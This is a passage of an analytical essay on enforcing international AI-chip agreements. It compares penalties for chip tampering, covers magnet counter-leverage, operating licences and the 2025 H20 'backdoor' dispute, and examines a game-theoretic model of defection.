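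With the earlier numbers and *f* at 0.1, the chance of punishment after detection has to be 0.625 instead of 0.5. Strict repair records would let A punish real tampering more often without punishing more accidents.

### What a weakened threat still deters

B's uncertainty about A makes it possible to estimate how much a lack of escalation dominance matters. Suppose B knows *K* and *R* but thinks *D* is equally likely to take any value between 4 and 16. B can then calculate the probability that *D* exceeds the cost of punishing. The last column of the table shows the largest gain that the threat would deter B from pursuing, with *p* at 0.8 and *L* at 15 as before.

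| Chance of retaliation (*r*) | A's expected cost | Chance of punishment (*c*) | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 12.8 | 0.27 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.17 | 2 |

A threat to punish tampering is weaker if A lacks escalation dominance, but it still has some effect. If A had escalation dominance, B would not retaliate, and the threat would deter tampering worth up to 12 to B. With a 50 per cent chance of retaliation, A could still deter the tampering in the example, which is worth 6. With a 90 per cent chance, A could not deter that tampering, but it could deter tampering worth 3. Even if retaliation were certain, the same threat would deter B slightly.

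The result depends on B's uncertainty about *D*. If B were sure that *D* was 10, a 90 per cent chance of retaliation would reduce *c* to zero, and the threat would deter nothing. If that chance were 50 per cent, punishment would be certain. A state therefore gains from keeping others unsure how much it cares when its threat looks weak, and from removing that doubt when its threat looks strong.

A could also try to make up for a low chance of punishment with a harsher penalty. When *c* is 0.27, *L* would have to rise from 15 to about 28 to deter a gain of 6. But B would then have more to recover by retaliating. In the earlier calculation, B would accept a 55 per cent risk of further escalation, up from 22.5 per cent. The harsher penalty could therefore make punishment less likely.

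## Which punishments hold up against counter-leverage

When country A finds broken seals on country B's chips, it has to consider how severe a penalty would be, how soon it would hurt B, and how much it would hurt A. It also has to consider how B would probably respond, because a harsher penalty can provoke retaliation. The table compares five penalties on these points. Its entries are judgements, since no government appears to have used any of these penalties against tampering.

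| Penalty | How soon B feels it | Cost to A | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Weeks | Small | Delays, or a refusal to admit inspectors |
| Halt to new chips | Months to years | Lost sales | Slower magnet licences, perhaps a cut-off |
| Withheld operating licences | Days to weeks | Lost sales, and fewer willing buyers later | A magnet cut-off, and more tampering |
| Wider trade sanctions | Days for finance, months for equipment | Losses in several industries, including allies' | Severe, through any chokepoint B has |
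| Ending A's own compliance | As soon as A changes what its chips do | The safety that the agreement provided | B stops complying openly |

### Inspections, chip sales and wider sanctions

Extra inspections are the easiest penalty to impose and the least likely to start a dispute over magnets. In the imagined case, A's inspectors checked one chip in a thousand, which would have given them a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips. If A insisted on checking one in ten, the chance would rise to 65 per cent. B would have to interrupt its work more often and let more foreigners into its data centres, which is a modest loss. Most of the deterrence would come later, because B could expect A to catch its next attempt.

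This penalty works only if B lets inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors can, for example, count chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building. If B's government refuses them entry, it can't blame a careless contractor, and A would find a harsher penalty easier to justify to its allies.

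On-site audits are also less effective when the buyer knows the date, because it can move incriminating equipment first. The Chip Security Act would accept periodic on-site audits, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal experience, objects that these need not be random.

Other proposals use access to new chips as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. That gives a country a strong incentive to comply if it can't buy them elsewhere.

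The United States has few sales to China left to halt, and Congress may impose other penalties before any tampering occurs. Global News reported that Congress is considering a measure that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If these restrictions are already in place, Washington can no longer threaten to impose them in response to tampering. It could offer to lift them in return for good behaviour, but China may by then have learned to do without the goods.

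Wider sanctions are also costly for other countries. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. If A cut off equipment or banks to punish a few thousand broken seals, its allies would bear losses in a dispute they had not started, and B would have little reason left not to use its own chokepoints.

### How operating licences remove the delay

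Operating licences would give the exporter a quick, narrow penalty. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, suggests using them when an owner has obtained a chip in breach of an export agreement or refuses a legally required check. It notes that some businesses already use this kind of hardware licence.

The exporter must keep renewing the licence, so an installed chip depends on continued supply, just as a motor factory depends on magnets. In the earlier invented example of a long contest, the chip state conceded after 12 months, while the mineral state could have lasted 20 because its installed chips kept working. Suppose the chip state also withholds licences, which lapse after a month, and the mineral state then loses 5 units a month. The mineral state reaches its limit of 40 units after nine months and concedes first. It would also concede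 first at any other monthly loss above about 3.6 units.

A could also fit the penalty to the offence. If each licence covers one chip, A might stop a single data centre for a week and restart it the day B admitted more inspectors. A could also correct a mistaken sale. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, covers Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy or handle Nvidia's H200 chips. Reporters found little evidence that one of them, New Matrix, existed in China. After an ordinary sale to such a company, the exporter can only refuse the next order. With operating licences, the exporter could also stop the chips it had already delivered.

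This penalty is poorly suited to tampering, however, because an altered chip may run without a licence. The penalty would then fall on the chips B had left intact, giving B a strong reason to alter those too. If B's engineers had to open every machine and could unlock 1,000 chips a month, they would need eight years to unlock the roughly 96,000 intact chips in the imagined case. If they found a software flaw common to all the chips, they might unlock them within days, and A would lose both its leverage and its monitoring. Aarne and Petrie accept that such a flaw is difficult to rule out. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

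### The H20 dispute

A buyer can escape the penalty of having its chips disabled remotely by not buying them. China has already discouraged the use of a foreign chip because it suspected that someone could disable it this way.

In July 2025 Nvidia was preparing to resume Chinese sales of its weaker H20 chip. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The official account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025),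 names none of these experts and cites no test of an H20. The lawmakers' proposal concerned future rules, so it was not evidence about the H20 either.

Nvidia denied the charge in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 with a back door for the government, and noted that researchers had found fundamental flaws in it. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

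Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret switches, and an operating licence doesn't have to be secret. But Nvidia's parking brake comparison also fits an open licence fairly well. The concern about a single point of failure also applies, because anyone who disabled the renewal system could eventually stop every chip that relied on it.

The denial did not satisfy Beijing. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Chinese officials later held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved, although those chips were much better than the H20.

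It is hard to tell how much fear of a remote shutdown contributed to these decisions. The stricter advice for government work suggests the fear mattered, because a shutdown would do the most harm there. But Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning was a convenient way to persuade them. When Beijing made some H200 buyers purchase Chinese chips as well, it was pursuing industrial policy more than security.

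Some Chinese defence buyers seem to have been less worried than the regulator. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that Washington had blacklisted for military ties. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or equivalents. This is weak evidence about the warning's effect, because the records begin three years before it and don't show what the suppliers delivered.

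American proposals have since moved closer to what the regulator said it feared. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Democratic congressman Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring operating licences for advanced chips, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that American pressure on Nvidia could speed up the shift to domestic chips (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). They had an interest in saying so, but the prediction fits what Beijing had been doing for over a year.

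An invented example shows when a buyer would accept the risk of a shutdown. A domestic chip does work worth 1 over its life, and a governed foreign chip at the same price does work worth 1.3. If the exporter withholds its licence at some point, the buyer loses half the foreign chip's work on average, plus another 1 because so many chips stop at once. The buyer should choose the governed chip only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 18 per cent. If domestic chips improve until the foreign chip does only 1.1 times as much work, that limit falls to about 6 per cent.

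An exporter would therefore find it easiest to sell such chips to countries with no good alternative. Many of those countries also have no chokepoints of their own, so the exporter could punish them by halting sales and would need the licences less. The licences would add most against a country like China, which is among the least likely to accept them.

### Reassuring the buyer

Designers can make operating licences less alarming, but this often makes them weaker as a punishment. Aarne and Petrie describe one version in which each chip needs a licence from the government of the place where it operates. This would help B stop smugglers and criminals, but A could not use it against B's government. They also suggest that chips in small clusters might always be allowed to run. B could then keep some essential services going during a dispute, and A's penalty would do less harm.

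They also suggest that several major states could each have the power to license a chip, with any one state's signature being enough, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Suppose A shares this power with two other states, each of which would join A in refusing with a probability of 0.7 after proven tampering, but only 0.2 if A merely wanted a trade concession. If they decide independently, A can stop B's chips 49 per cent of the time in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. B can then be fairly confident that A won't misuse the licences, but A's threat falls slightly short of the minimum 50 per cent chance of punishment needed in the earlier example. It would be weaker still if B used its magnets to win over one of the other states.

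The exporter could also give the buyer a reason to accept the risk. CNAS recommends rewarding chip firms that add security features with better access to foreign markets, such as looser export rules for lower-risk customers in China. A company that could otherwise buy no advanced chips might accept one that a foreign government could switch off. Its own government might still forbid the purchase, as Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests.

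### Hostages on both sides

When two powers police each other, B must also worry that A will tamper with A's own governed chips. B can then use its magnets to hold A to its promises.

Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such exposure can be useful. Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court, and the rival could trust their promises because breaking one would endanger the relatives. Schelling saw a stable nuclear balance as a modern version of this exchange, with whole populations as the hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*. A supplier may be reluctant to build a factory that suits only one customer, because the customer could cancel its orders afterwards. If the customer puts up something valuable that it would lose by cancelling, the supplier can safely build. Williamson argued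 that two companies can achieve a similar effect by supplying each other.

Chips and magnets could support an agreement in the same way. Suppose A would gain 6 from tampering, and B has a 0.8 chance of detecting it and would then punish A with probability 0.7. If B can impose a loss of 15 by withholding magnets, A's expected loss is 8.4, which is more than it would gain. If A has built enough magnet factories to reduce that loss to 5, its expected loss is only 2.8, so it would benefit from tampering. B would then have less reason to trust A or to accept limits on its own chips. On this view, American efforts to replace Chinese magnets could make a future agreement harder to enforce against the United States, even though they would protect it in a trade conflict. Chinese efforts to replace American chips could likewise make an agreement harder to enforce against China.

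The objection is that B can withhold its magnets not only when A tampers, but also when A justly punishes B or raises a tariff. B can then use them to shield a violator or to win unrelated disputes. China introduced magnet licensing in April 2025 in response to tariffs, and fear of China's reaction may have shielded Megaspeed.

Williamson recognised that the holder of a hostage might invent a breach to keep it. He therefore advised giving a hostage that matters to the giver but has little value to the holder. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one.

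By this standard, magnets are a fairly safe hostage. China loses sales when it withholds them, and gains only if the other side makes concessions. Operating licences are more dangerous. If A switches off B's data centres, A slows a rival's AI development, which may be worth a lot to A even if B has done nothing wrong, so B has good reason to fear that A will find a pretext to do it.

Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing through operating licences. Both sides could then threaten the same kind of harm, and neither threat would take effect sooner, whereas cutting off magnets does harm sooner than cutting off new chips. They expect states to use this veto rarely, but think it would give lagging states the leverage to make leading states slow down or share technology. A state could use the same leverage to demand something unrelated to AI.

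In a variant where the chips lock unless all the major powers sign regular updates, a state that had secretly freed its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the powers, or even one, extend the current permission. This protects the others from blackmail but makes it harder to punish a state by refusing to sign.

A neutral holder could limit the misuse of hostages by both sides. For example, A might deposit a year's licence renewals with a third country, which would release them each month unless an agreed panel found that B had tampered. B might deposit six months' supply of magnets there, which would go to A if B halted exports without a finding against A. Neither side could then use the deposits as weapons in a tariff dispute. The protection would only be temporary, since B would still control its magnet factories and A would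 still control the next generation of chips.

### Ending the agreement as the punishment

Two powers that police each other can also punish violations without trade sanctions. If one breaks the agreement, the other can stop complying too. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine when this prospect would deter both.

In the model, two equally placed states have agreed to limit AI development. Each can comply or can secretly break the rules to get ahead. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins. Either the race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both sides, or one side wins a dominant position. The model uses four quantities:

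- U(C) is the value to each side of keeping the agreement, which the model sets at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on the same scale. At 1.5, winning is worth one and a half times as much as keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a side wins, provided there is no catastrophe, if it was the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement.

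Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The first side to defect can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), while a side that complies keeps 1. Cooperation is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so defecting is worthwhile only if the first defector's chance of winning exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Two equal states would each have an even chance in an open race, so the head start would have to raise the defector's chance from 0.5 to above 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think governed chips could plausibly reveal a violation early enough to prevent such a lead.

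The limit depends heavily on the value of winning. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start would make defection worthwhile. If P(doom) then rises to one in three, the limit recovers to 0.75. The limit also depends on how bad losing is. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a nuclear war or an AI disaster. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, because the gamble would be less frightening.

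If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, neither side will defect even if the first defector is sure to beat its rival. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the stability condition gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own condition. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is one in three, but the printed formula gives two in three. The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2. For more valuable prizes, the printed formula makes agreements look safer than they are. When U(W) is 4, it gives 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 in the example.

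The model also applies to the decision to join. With U(W) at 1.5, a state that expected an 80 per cent chance of winning would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. If the lagging side were China, an obvious concession would be a guaranteed supply of magnets.

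When the violation is large, A's threat to race in response is more credible than a chip ban. If B's head start gives it a 0.7 chance of winning, A can still expect 1.35 × 0.3, or about 0.4, from racing, but nothing if it stays out and loses. A can race without an ally's consent and even if it sells B nothing. B could threaten to withhold magnets unless A kept to the limits, but that would work only if A feared a magnet shortage more than B's victory.

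How quickly A can respond depends on the kind of agreement. If the two sides only verify each other's compliance, A can put its chips to other uses at once. If the chips enforce the rules, A has to defeat its own safeguards first, while B's lead grows. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification agreements would probably be more stable, as long as they addressed the underlying risks. But if one collapsed, both sides would immediately have large amounts of computing power available for dangerous work.

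The threat to leave is much weaker against small violations, because carrying it out destroys the agreement it is meant to protect. Suppose B has altered a few dozen chips, and the slightly damaged agreement is still worth 0.9 to A. Leaving would start a race worth perhaps 0.6 to A, so B can expect A to stay. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats defection as all or nothing, whereas real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden AI model in a secret data centre. They doubt that more detail would overturn their main findings. They may be right about large violations, but their model contains no penalty suited to a few dozen altered chips.

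A could respond to a violation of that size with more inspections. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust, if it had not already gained too large an advantage. B's government might agree to this more readily than to a sanction, because it could present the inspectors as helping to find its careless contractor.
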